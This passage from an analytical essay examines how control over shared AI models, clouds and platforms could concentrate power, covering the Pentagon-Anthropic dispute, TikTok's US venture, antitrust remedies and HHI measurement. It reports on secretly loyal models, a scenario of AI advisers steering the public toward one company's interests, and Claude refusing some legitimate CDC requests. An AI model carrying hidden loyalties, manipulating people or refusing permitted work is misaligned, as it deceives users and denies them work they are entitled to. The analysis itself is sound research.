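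Google covers even more layers than SpaceX. It makes chips, rents out computers, trains Gemini and owns Android, YouTube and the dominant search engine, and its two founders hold a majority of Alphabet's votes. Mark Zuckerberg has similar control of Meta. Investors accept this arrangement partly because it lets founders make long-term decisions that other shareholders would block. But it also means that a single person's change of mind could be enough for the third link.

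A 2024 act of Congress ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a US ban, and the Supreme Court upheld the act in January 2025. To comply, a joint venture took over the US app's data security, recommendation system and moderation a year later. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX each took 15%, ByteDance kept 19.9%, and other investors took the rest. ByteDance's own TikTok companies still handle advertising and online shopping.

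No shareholder in TikTok's US venture has a majority. Oracle has the widest reach, since it hosts the US app's data and recommendation system and also rents computers to OpenAI and Anthropic, but its 15% stake doesn't let it set TikTok's rules alone. The government may have had more influence than any investor, because the act let the president decide whether a sale met its requirements. The government used a security law to choose who could control what tens of millions of people see, although nobody has shown that it also chose the content.

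### Pressure without an order

Officials can also press a company in private. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users sued federal officials who had urged platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. A federal appeals court found that some agencies had probably coerced platforms. In June 2024 the Supreme Court voted six to three to dismiss the case without deciding whether the pressure was lawful.

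The majority held that the plaintiffs had no standing (the right to bring the case) because they hadn't shown that a particular official's pressure had caused a particular platform to restrict their posts. The platforms had been removing similar material before the officials contacted them, and often made their own decisions. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought at least one plaintiff had shown enough to have standing. He warned that officials would learn that a sophisticated campaign of pressure could succeed where a crude one would fail.

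Two months later, Zuckerberg wrote to Congress that Biden administration officials had repeatedly pressed Meta to remove COVID-19 posts, including jokes. He said the pressure was wrong but the decisions had been Meta's own. The court had faced the same difficulty. A person whose post was deleted by several networks in the same week would still need to find out which official had contacted which company, and whether the company would have deleted the post anyway.

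A month before *Murthy*, the Supreme Court unanimously confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech. The difficulty is proving that an official has done so. Pressure on a shared supplier could be even harder to trace than pressure on a platform, because the user doesn't know the supplier exists.

A government can sometimes control what a shared service offers just by making a demand of the company that runs it. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration officers, from its app store after the Justice Department demanded it without a court order. Apple said that law enforcement had told it about safety risks. The removal stopped new iPhone users from installing the app. In this case, though, the government's role was visible because the attorney general announced the demand publicly.

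### The government as a customer

A government can also attach conditions to what it buys. President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed in July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Neutrality means that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a harmful ideology. A supplier that breaks these terms may have to pay for removing its model.

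The order covers only the models federal agencies buy, and it says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. It also lets a supplier show compliance by disclosing the instructions it gives the model. A supplier could therefore write a separate system prompt for government customers and leave everyone else's unchanged.

The effect on other customers would depend on how a maker complied. A system prompt can apply to one customer, but a maker that changed its training might prefer to train one model that satisfies the government and sell it to everybody, to avoid paying for two. No published evidence shows that a maker has done this because of the order, though outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a maker made such a change because of the order or for its own reasons. Officials also have some discretion over what counts as "neutral", so a cautious supplier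 may avoid anything they might dislike.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The clearest test of a government's power over a model maker began as a contract dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

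On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk and stop other agencies from working with it, or might compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, an emergency law. Using that law would imply that the Pentagon needed Claude, which conflicts with treating it as too dangerous to use.

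Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth said that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The government's personnel office blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury removed it by the end of the following week. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic "per POTUS" (the president). Agencies with very different jobs dropped the same supplier within days, though they all answer to the same president. The order to contractors is more relevant to a control layer, because it reached companies the government doesn't own.

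That order was also the stronger threat. Anthropic's main Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the company says the designation cost it billions in lost business, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The government's case depended on the second link, whether the supplier can change the component remotely. A Pentagon memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Judge Rita Lin found that it couldn't. Once the Pentagon has installed a version of Claude, Anthropic can't see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. A hotel that calls Claude through Anthropic's API has none of these protections unless it arranges them.

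Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, holding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on a separate designation under a different law. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the 2–1 majority said Anthropic could enforce its restrictions "through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system would fail to act. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate an installed model. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority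 also held that the law doesn't require malice.

Almost every software supplier can influence its product in this sense. The firm asks whether a cloud company that threatens to cut off a customer over unpaid bills would now count as a security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that contractors would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. She thought Congress intended the law for threats such as foreign sabotage.

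The appeals court's ruling still stands. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably rehear this one.

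Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the dispute a warning shot. It shows that a government will use purchasing and security law to try to change a model maker's rules. But the attempt was public, and the government didn't get the change it wanted. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case file, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, lists briefs for Anthropic from 149 former judges, retired military officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google. The government also found it hard to do without the company. In April, according to press reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Anthropic's new model, Mythos.

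The effect on other suppliers may matter more, but it's harder to observe. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. If a supplier quietly accepted a government's terms to avoid a similar fight, there would be no court record of it.

The Pentagon also had a reasonable worry. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations, and a private supplier does exercise a form of control when it restricts what a government may do. Whether those restrictions are a danger or a safeguard depends on who people trust more with the particular use, the company or the government.

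### Hidden changes and careless ones

An insider or intruder could also train a model to serve someone's interests while appearing to behave normally. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calls this a secret loyalty and says it may become possible as AI advances, but gives no example. A cruder insider change may already have happened, since xAI blamed an unauthorised edit for Grok's "white genocide" answers in May 2025. Users noticed the answers almost immediately.

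A supplier's choices can spread to its customers without anyone intending it. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Lin found no sign that Anthropic had done this maliciously or even carelessly. Its default restrictions suited the general public but not people who study diseases. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but a small company might not get the same attention.

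Small effects can go unnoticed when they are spread across many services. Suppose 1,000 forums use the same moderation classifier, and 950 of them never check an update. The new version hides one extra harmless post in every 200. If each forum has 400 posts a day, it loses two, which its staff would probably never notice. Together, the 950 forums lose 1,900 harmless posts a day.

Nobody has gained control through this convergence, but the forums have got used to accepting updates unchecked, which would help anyone who later wanted to make a deliberate change. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told the podcast host Qureshi that she worries more about powerful people seeking such control on purpose, and thinks they probably will.

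### Where the links have appeared together

Some of the cases come closer to completing the chain than others.

| Case | Many services depend on it | Supplier can change it for all | One actor directs it | Unnoticed or unopposed | Protects itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Union and the AP, 1870s | Yes | Yes, through prices and access | Yes, the two companies together | Partly, since newspapers stayed quiet but Congress didn't | Yes, for decades |
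| Perspective's updates | Yes | Yes | Jigsaw could, but nobody has shown a political aim | Probably unnoticed by many users | No, Jigsaw is closing it |
| Grok's instructions, 2025 | Few outside Musk's companies | Yes, in Grok's own products | Yes | No | No |
| Claude and the Pentagon, 2026 | Yes, agencies and contractors | Only by supplying a new version | The government tried and failed | No | Too early to say |
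| China's moderation rules | Yes | Yes | Yes, the state | Mostly unopposed | Yes |

China is the only one of these cases with all five links around AI tools. But the Party controlled the courts, the press and the companies before it had moderation classifiers, so the tools extended power it had gained in other ways. China is therefore weak evidence that a company or a government could gain such power by controlling an AI supplier.

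The telegraph is better evidence for that, because private companies built their position themselves. A contract between Western Union and the AP also protected that position, but no AI supplier outside China has a documented arrangement like it.

### From a control layer to extreme concentration

Some researchers worry about a much greater concentration of power than a shared supplier with too much influence. Stead and Hobbs define extreme concentration as a situation in which AI lets one actor or a small group acquire enough power to severely disempower most people, in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. Acquisition, disempowerment and entrenchment must all be present. A company with the best AI model has acquired power, but it doesn't meet the definition if voters and courts can still restrain it.

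An actor might acquire power by seizing a widely used AI system, or by having chips that others lack. It could then disempower people by deciding what their AI assistants tell them, or by setting terms for businesses that can't operate without its models. Its position could become entrenched if society couldn't function without these systems. Replacing officials and soldiers with loyal AI systems would also free a leader from depending on people who might refuse an order.

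Stead and Hobbs try to define extreme concentration but don't estimate how likely it is. Their evidence on current concentration is mainly about hardware. They report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of AI chip sales by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. The second figure is higher than Epoch AI's ownership estimates suggest, so it may count something different, such as cloud services. Either way, the figures describe the first link and provide little evidence about the other four.

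80,000 Hours illustrates the danger with an invented scenario. In 2029 a US company, Apex AI, builds an AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The government puts all American AI development under a secret council, where Apex wins three of the nine seats and supplies the computer systems. By 2032 AI companies pay most federal taxes. When the president tries to block Apex's merger with a rival, the council's AI systems forecast economic collapse, and people's own AI advisers give them persuasive arguments for the merger. By 2035 the two companies' systems draft most of the council's proposals and filter the news, so hardly anyone can see how much power the executives have.

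All five links are present in this story, but the outcome depends mostly on the last two, which have the least evidence. The advisers succeed because most people rely on one of two companies, whose models favour the same merger. In real experiments, most of the effect of one conversation faded within months, though advisers that people consulted every day might renew it. The scenario also depends on journalists, judges and rival companies either trusting these advisers or having no better source of information.

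80,000 Hours calls the scenario very stylised. It describes several economic routes, such as one company outgrowing the rest of the world, as "quite speculative", and considers a sudden AI lead large enough to overpower a country more speculative still. It uses "epistemic interference" to mean damage to people's ability to understand events and organise a response, including through secrecy, biased advisers, persuasion campaigns and change too fast for people to follow. 80,000 Hours says this is the least studied of its three main routes, after power grabs and economic forces, and probably wouldn't lead to extreme concentration on its own. Interference could still make the other two routes harder to stop.

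These sources aren't independent of one another, because Hadshar wrote the 80,000 Hours article and also gave feedback on Stead and Hobbs's definition. But she has also described to Qureshi how the outcome might come about without a coup. In that version, Americans still vote, but parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI systems from large technology companies. Voters are content because the government pays them well, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment.

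Hadshar said in the same interview, recorded in December 2025, that she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration if AI stopped advancing at that point. She would expect only the kind of corporate influence that has existed before. Her larger fear depends on AI eventually doing most or all human work. People could then no longer pressure a government or an employer by refusing to work, and a small group could carry out huge projects without the cooperation of many others.

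## What keeps the shared components from coming under one actor?

Rivalry between model makers, open-weight models and competition law make it harder for one actor to control the components that many services share. They work best against problems customers can see, such as high prices or a refusal of service, and do much less about a small bias that nobody notices.

### Rivalry between model makers

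A supplier that abuses its position can lose customers if they notice and have alternatives. In July 2026 they had many. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 that month, and Taboga (2026) compared it with its rivals in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. Prices are per million tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes.

| Model | Maker | Price of output | Cost of running one set of standard tests | Tokens written per second |
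|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $6.00 | $640 | 52 |
| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu AI | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |

Kimi K3 came third on the tests, behind the models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It narrowed the gap between open-weight and closed models. The previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, had been about five points behind the best closed model. American companies responded with a quick series of new releases.

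Customers do switch between AI models. Taboga reports that closed American models had fallen to 23% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. Closed models had 80% of usage in the estimate Brookings reported, though the two figures may not count the same traffic. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the leading models change often. A later version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis estimates that the price of a given level of ability has fallen roughly a thousandfold.

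Customers don't treat AI models as interchangeable, since some pay Anthropic eleven times Zhipu's price. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, concludes that many users will pay more for quality and reliability, and that many nearly free models never come into regular use. Demirer and colleagues found that more firms now use several models, but most still send the bulk of their work to one.

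Individuals spread their use more widely. In a survey reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82% of 170 active users had used at least two AI assistants and 53% at least three. The respondents were unusually keen on technology, and OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service built for switching between models. Neither set of figures would include a hotel whose recruitment software came with a model built in.

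*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes two reasons why switching suppliers can also get harder while prices fall. Suppliers use different formats for connecting a model to tools, so a customer who switches has to rewrite those connections. Suppliers can also charge less for text they have recently processed and stored, which gives customers a reason to keep long-running work with one supplier.

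Providers can compete on price because customers can see what they are charged. Customers would have to discover a hidden slant in a model before they could switch providers because of it, and a hotel that uses a model to rank job applicants has no easy way of knowing that it ranks some good ones too low.

### Is the value leaving the models?

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that model makers are losing the advantage that would let them dominate. Most of their training text comes from the public internet, which any rival can collect. Each new generation of models cost far more to train than the last but improved by less. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of under $6 million. Later that year, OpenAI used less computing power for the first stage of training GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, and got a better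 model through further training. Grogan concludes that profits will go to companies that build products on top of models.

The DeepSeek figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Taboga notes that it covers the base model's training but not earlier research or failed experiments, and that later analysts doubted DeepSeek's account of its costs. Use of closed models kept growing in the eighteen months after DeepSeek's release. Kimi K3 sold at half OpenAI's price, a much smaller discount than DeepSeek's.

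Share prices suggest which companies are exposed to competition from cheap models. Around Kimi K3's release, Zhipu AI fell 35% and another Chinese model maker, MiniMax, fell 17%, while Alphabet lost 6.5% and Microsoft 0.5%. Other news moved markets in the same days, so the release may not explain all of this. Taboga argues that cheap models shift profits towards companies with customers, computers and bundled products. That shift would weaken power over the model, but it would benefit companies including the cloud and app owners that many services already depend on.

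### What open weights remove, and what they leave

Open weights prevent control that depends on changing a model remotely, because the maker can't reach copies that services run themselves. Grogan calls open-weight models the easiest for a government to govern, because no vendor can withdraw them.

Copies of a model share its faults. If the maker filtered pages about a strike out of the training data, a thousand services running their own copies will give the same poor answer about it until someone corrects each copy. No single actor is directing these services, but the people affected may see little difference from a case where one is. The maker also decides whether to publish the next version.

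Most services will not run the largest models themselves. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Storing them at one byte each takes 2,800 gigabytes, the entire memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips, and answering requests takes more. Even Moonshot, Kimi's developer, had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the computers to meet demand.

A service that wants such a model therefore rents it from a host. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) compared hosts of the same open models and found that prices differed by up to 8.8 times and response times by up to 68 times, while accuracy on harder tasks could differ by tens of percentage points. Price did not predict accuracy, since some cheap hosts matched the best and others were much worse. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists some of the possible problems, including hosts that cut long inputs short and uncertainty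 about which model is running.

A company that hosts an open-weight model can swap the model or refuse a customer, so it has some of the power that the maker gave up by releasing the weights. The customer is still better off than with a closed model, because another host can offer the same weights the next day, and a large enough customer can buy chips and run the model itself. That advantage shrinks if the hosts all rent from the same three cloud companies.

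### How far each service can adapt a model

Suppose two hotels use the same model to rank the same applicants. One tells it to favour people who can work evenings, and the other tells it to favour experience of large events. A caterer ranks fortieth at the first hotel and sixth at the second. But if she has a foreign diploma and the model undervalues those, she loses places on both lists, because neither hotel's instructions mention diplomas.

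In the study of 50 language models, changing the instructions was enough to vary one model's predictions. Extra training can change a model more, as the Llama 2 experiment with scripted news articles showed. A service can use such training to move a model away from its maker's preferences, but it needs examples of what it wants, staff to test the result, and some idea of what is wrong with the model.

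How much control a service gains by adapting a model also depends on who holds the weights. A hotel that fine-tunes a closed model usually gets a version that runs only on the supplier's computers, so the supplier can retire it. With an open-weight model, the hotel keeps the fine-tuned version. Small services will often skip fine-tuning and accept the default settings, so the supplier's choices apply to the customers least able to check them.

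### The Google search case

In the United States, the main legal remedy so far comes from the case over Google's search monopoly. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) bars Google from requiring phone makers to install its Gemini assistant to get its app store, and from paying them to refuse rival assistants. It also limits deals that make Google's search or AI products the default to one year.

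Google must also sell competitors data about its search index and its users' searches at marginal cost, and supply them with search results for five years. In the first year, a competitor may use Google's results for at most 40% of its US queries. This limit then falls, to push competitors to build their own search engines. Makers of AI assistants can qualify, but only with a plan to compete in search or search advertising. The judgment lasts six years.

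Little of the data sharing had started by the spring. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reported in May that Google had not yet had to hand over data, because officials had not settled the licence terms or privacy rules. Google is appealing to have the whole ruling overturned and AI companies excluded from the data. Koenig's *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (2026) reported that in November the committee of experts overseeing the remedy told the judge that Google could share results with AI companies while blocking "grounding", the practice of basing AI answers on search results. That condition would rule out one of the most obvious uses of the results.

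Google can still pay to be the default. The states in the case want the appeals court to ban such payments, arguing that Google is otherwise "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The court will hear the appeal in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

### Europe's two laws

The European Commission made its draft rules for Android binding on 16 July 2026, under the Digital Markets Act. According to The Hacker News' *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen* (2026), Google must give rival assistants the same access as Gemini to 11 features, most of them by August 2027. For five of these, including the ability to operate other apps, Google may require certification by an independent body first. Google can't revoke an assistant's certificate, but it approves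 the certifiers and can drop one.

A second decision requires Google to share anonymised search data from January 2027. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) confirms that chatbots with search functions are eligible to receive it. Google has challenged both decisions in court. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that EU courts have never suspended a requirement of the Act, but argues that Google has a better case for suspension than earlier challengers because it can't take back data once rivals have it.

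The EU's access rules also have drawbacks for European users. Apple decided not to launch its new Siri AI in the EU with iOS 27, saying the rules would give any AI system nearly unlimited access to a user's device. The Commission replied that Apple had failed to find a solution that met EU privacy and security standards and had asked for a blanket exemption (MacRumors, *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access*, 2026).

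Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents from model makers, test their models, require changes and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also fine the makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its first choice is private "technical compliance dialogues", according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) doubts that the EU AI Office has enough staff, and cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising these models by 2030.

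These measures would do little for the caterer if an assistant's answers about permits slightly favoured one trade association. The search judgment and the Digital Markets Act govern distribution, data and access to phones. The AI Act lets officials examine a model, but its strictest duties concern large-scale risks, and a slant on one local subject might never count as one. The measures also don't address shared lists such as Mastercard's, private pressure from officials, or one person's ownership of a network, a model and a satellite service.

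### Proposals for the gaps

Several researchers have proposed ways to fill these gaps. They would weaken different links in the chain, and somebody has to pay for each.

| Proposal | Link it would weaken | Likely payer |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant neutrality | Dependence on a default assistant, and unnoticed changes | Phone makers and assistant makers that profit from exclusive deals |
| Agents that answer to users | One actor's ability to direct what agents do | Taxpayers for public computing, and users for private hosting |
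| Collective user power | One owner's ability to set the rules, and users' inability to resist | Platforms, plus users' own time |
| Commons-run AI | One actor's ability to direct a model | Taxpayers and members |
| Published rules for models | Unnoticed changes | Model makers, and whoever checks them |

**Assistant neutrality.** In a Berkeley Technology Law Journal post, Anita Srinivasan argues that the Google judgment does not address how assistants construct their answers. She wants US regulators to require that people can easily change which assistant a button or wake word opens, that assistants show their sources, and that assistant makers can buy access to search indexes on fair terms. Regulators would publish a few figures, such as how often answers name their sources. This would cost little and avoid telling companies what to say. But a list of sources doesn't reveal what an answer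 left out, and in the French regulator's test ChatGPT drew on Reddit far more often than it cited the site.

**Agents that answer to users.** Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect the first successful agents to belong to large platforms and serve those platforms' interests. They propose "agent advocates", which would run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud and have no obligations to any platform. An office manager's agent, for example, would have no reason to prefer caterers who pay commission. The plan needs public access to computing power and independent models, common standards, and rules that stop platforms from shutting such agents out. Those rules are the hardest part, since Amazon and JPMorgan refused access to much better-funded agents in 2026, partly for sensible security reasons.

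**Collective user power.** In *Platform Federalism*, Monteiro (2026) argues that the usual remedies fail. He thinks forced neutrality is unworkable because every social network needs moderation, and that reporting duties regulate how a platform governs but leave it in charge. He proposes that user communities set most content and ranking rules, with a few powers reserved for the platform. Users would bargain collectively over how to divide these powers, and Congress could make platforms' protection from liability for users' posts depend on accepting this arrangement. Bluesky's labellers are a looser version of this idea. Communities could still depend on one shared classifier to apply their different rules.

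**Commons-run AI.** *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the economist Elinor Ostrom's work on fisheries and irrigation to AI. She studied systems in which the people who depend on a resource make and enforce the rules for it. Examples in AI include data trusts, publicly funded computing and BigScience, a collaboration that trained open language models on public supercomputers. The central requirement is that most people affected by the rules can help to change them, which companies and regulators don't normally allow. Garrido-Merchán identifies the weak points as a shortage of computing power, members who benefit without contributing, and companies that call a product open while keeping essential parts closed.

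Some model makers publish how they want their models to behave, so outsiders can compare a model's answers with its published rules. They could not do this with Perspective, whose updates were unannounced. A dated record of changes would help more than a statement of principles. Neither would reveal a secret instruction that breaks the rules unless somebody tested for it, but an employee who objected to the instruction could cite the published rules.

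### The case for some concentration

Fewer suppliers can be better in some ways. Small sites such as JustPaste.it need shared defences, and a common supplier can learn from an attack on one customer and protect the rest the same day.

Bias is also cheaper to find in one system. Suppose a proper audit of hiring software costs $200,000. If 500 employers use the same product, the audit costs $400 per employer. Auditing 500 separate products would cost $100 million, and most would probably go unexamined. Researchers could measure racial gaps across 1,746 positions because pymetrics held all the records, but only with the company's permission.

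The third argument is that close competition discourages safety testing. A developer with a year's lead over its nearest rival can spend two extra months on safety tests and lose only two months' sales, but one with a month's lead would fall behind. The rush of American releases after Kimi K3 fits this argument, although it doesn't show that anyone tested less.

Most of these benefits don't require one actor to make the decisions. Members of the terrorist-content database share fingerprints but still judge each match for themselves. Common audit methods could cut the cost of checking many products. Racing between developers is harder to prevent through voluntary cooperation, because each developer gains by breaking an agreement to slow down. A law that applied to all developers could work without merging them.

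### Governments as the single point of control

Many of these remedies give a government new power. Under the Google judgment, the US Justice Department and the states decide which competitors qualify for search data, and competitors that pose a national security risk do not qualify. The federal government has used a security label against Anthropic. Nobody has reported officials using the data rules to punish a company, but they could make a critic's assistant worse by denying its developer search data. In Europe, officials could also use their power to withdraw dangerous models against one they merely disliked, unless the courts stopped them.

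A government can also gain control through large private companies, since it is easier to pressure a few companies than thousands. Breaking up private control therefore protects against governments too, provided that the new regulator responsible for it has to give public reasons for its decisions and a court can overrule it quickly.

Open weights alone don't prevent one actor from controlling a shared model. Grogan welcomes them partly because a government that holds a model's weights no longer has to follow a company's rules. But if a ministry runs one copy for every school, benefits office and public broadcaster, the minister can alter the model for all of them, even though its maker can't.

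## Which measurements would reveal a unified control layer?

To find a unified control layer, an outsider would have to identify services that share a supplier, check whether they change together when the supplier changes something, and establish who can order the change. Financial regulators have begun to collect supplier records, but hardly anyone outside the companies checks whether services change together, and contracts that show who can order a change are usually private.

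Suppose ten separately owned apps each account for 10% of the time that people in one country spend reading news and talking online. Seven rent the AI model they use to moderate posts and answer questions from supplier A, two from supplier B and one from supplier C. The market would look competitive if we measured only ownership.

### Mapping the suppliers

For each app, a useful map needs to show who supplies the model, what the model does, who runs it, and whether the supplier can change it without the app's consent. If two apps use supplier A's model only to translate their help pages, for example, a change by A won't affect what people may post on either app.

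Some evidence of shared suppliers is public, because companies often list the contractors that handle personal data, and suppliers like to announce big customers. Behaviour can also be a clue, since two assistants that give the same odd answer to a nonsense question may be running the same model.

A supplier's own suppliers are harder to find. B may be a reseller that passes its customers' requests to A and returns the answers under its own brand. A would then handle requests from nine of the ten apps, and the owners of two of them might not know. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, gives a similar example in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). Some financial firms buy chips directly, but many more depend on chip makers through their cloud providers.

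Asking firms doesn't fully solve the problem, because some firms that buy and modify a model tell regulators it is "third-party" while others call it "internally developed". Two banks with the same model could therefore give opposite answers, and a bank that wanted to look independent could choose "internally developed".

A free model may not appear in any list of contracts, because a firm that uses it never signed one. This omission matters less for control, but it could hide a fault that many firms share.

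### Concentration at each layer

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) summarises a map in one number by adding up the squares of the percentage market shares. The ten apps score 10 × 10² = 1,000 when grouped by owner and 70² + 20² + 10² = 5,400 when grouped by model supplier.

The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* treats a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated and a rise of more than 100 points as significant. Officials presume that a merger harms competition if it causes a significant rise and either leaves the market highly concentrated or gives the merged firm more than 30% of it. The companies can try to rebut the presumption.

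These thresholds are in the 2023 merger guidelines, which restored levels first set in 1982. In *Merger Guidelines*, a memo he wrote as chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Ferguson (2025) told staff to keep using them. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the third quarter of 2026, still treats them as current.

Two of the ten apps could merge without triggering the presumption, because the HHI would rise only to 1,200. At the model layer, the HHI is three times the threshold, and A's share is more than twice the 30% threshold. But seven apps signed separate contracts and no merger took place, so merger officials have nothing to review. The thresholds are also meant to protect competition, and nobody has established what level of shared supply endangers speech or access to work.

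The result also depends on what the map covers:

- If B resells A's model, the HHI at the model layer is 90² + 10² = 8,200.
- If the map covers only moderation, and two of A's customers use their own moderators, the HHI is 50² + 20² + 3 × 10² = 3,200.
- If A and C rent computers from one cloud company and B rents from another, the HHI at the cloud layer is 80² + 20² = 6,800.

A modest HHI can also be misleading. Amazon, Microsoft and Google contribute only about 1,420 points to the HHI of the world cloud market. The total would pass 1,800, the threshold for "highly concentrated", only if several of the remaining companies were nearly as big as Google. The market may therefore fall below that threshold, even though a fault at Amazon disrupted thousands of companies in October 2025.

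Published summaries are often too coarse to show how concentrated supply is. The Financial Stability Board reports a UK survey in which the three most commonly named suppliers of AI models accounted for 44% of financial firms' mentions in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. That share is compatible with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) anywhere between about 650 and 1,900, depending on how the three divide it and how large the other suppliers are.

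A service can also disguise its dependence by signing contracts with three suppliers and sending nearly all its requests to one. Counting requests would expose this, but suppliers rarely publish how much each customer uses.

### Who can leave, and who has to agree

Even if any one of A's seven customers could move to B within a week, all seven might not be able to move at once, because B would go from two customers to nine and need four and a half times as much computing capacity. Moonshot's pause in Kimi subscriptions shows that capacity limits are a practical problem. An estimate of switching time should therefore include how long it would take if all customers left at once.

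The best evidence of whether an app can switch AI suppliers is a trial. The app could send a tenth of its requests to another supplier for a day, compare the decisions and record what broke. An untested backup contract can make an app look more independent than it is. The Financial Stability Board includes the cost and time of switching among its suggested indicators, but it found little evidence that regulators examine in depth how easily firms could replace an AI service.

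Another useful measurement is the smallest number of independent parties who could together change a rule for more than half of people's attention. If the ten owners each decide for themselves, six would have to agree. If all of A's customers accept its updates automatically, A can do it alone. If three of the seven test each update and can refuse it, A can change the rule for only 40% by itself. It would need B, whose two customers bring the total to 60%, so the number rises to two.

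The count should include governments. If a law lets one minister order all ten apps to remove a post, the count is one, even though the HHI by owner is only 1,000. The count should also reflect who controls the supplier, since one founder may hold most of the votes. Contracts and share registers show much of this, but private pressure or an unpublished side agreement could make the true number smaller than these records suggest.

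### Influence, added up person by person

Market shares don't show how much of each person's information comes from a single source. Andrea Prat's index in *Media Power* (2015) therefore starts with individual voters. He defines a media owner's power as the ability to get voters to elect a candidate they would have rejected if the news had been unbiased.

The index uses attention shares. If someone follows four news sources, each gets a quarter of that person's attention, and a source's attention share is the average fraction it gets across all voters. In Prat's example, a website reaches 50% of voters but has an attention share of 15%, because its readers follow several other sources. A television channel reaches 30% but has a share of 25%, because most of its viewers follow nothing else.

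In the simplest version, each voter remembers one news item, drawn at random from the sources they follow, and votes for the candidate it favours. Suppose a share *s* of honest news items favours the better candidate, and a biased owner has a share *a* of attention.

1. If every source is honest, the better candidate gets a share *s* of the votes.
2. If the owner publishes only items that favour the rival, the better candidate's share falls to (1 − *a*) × *s*.
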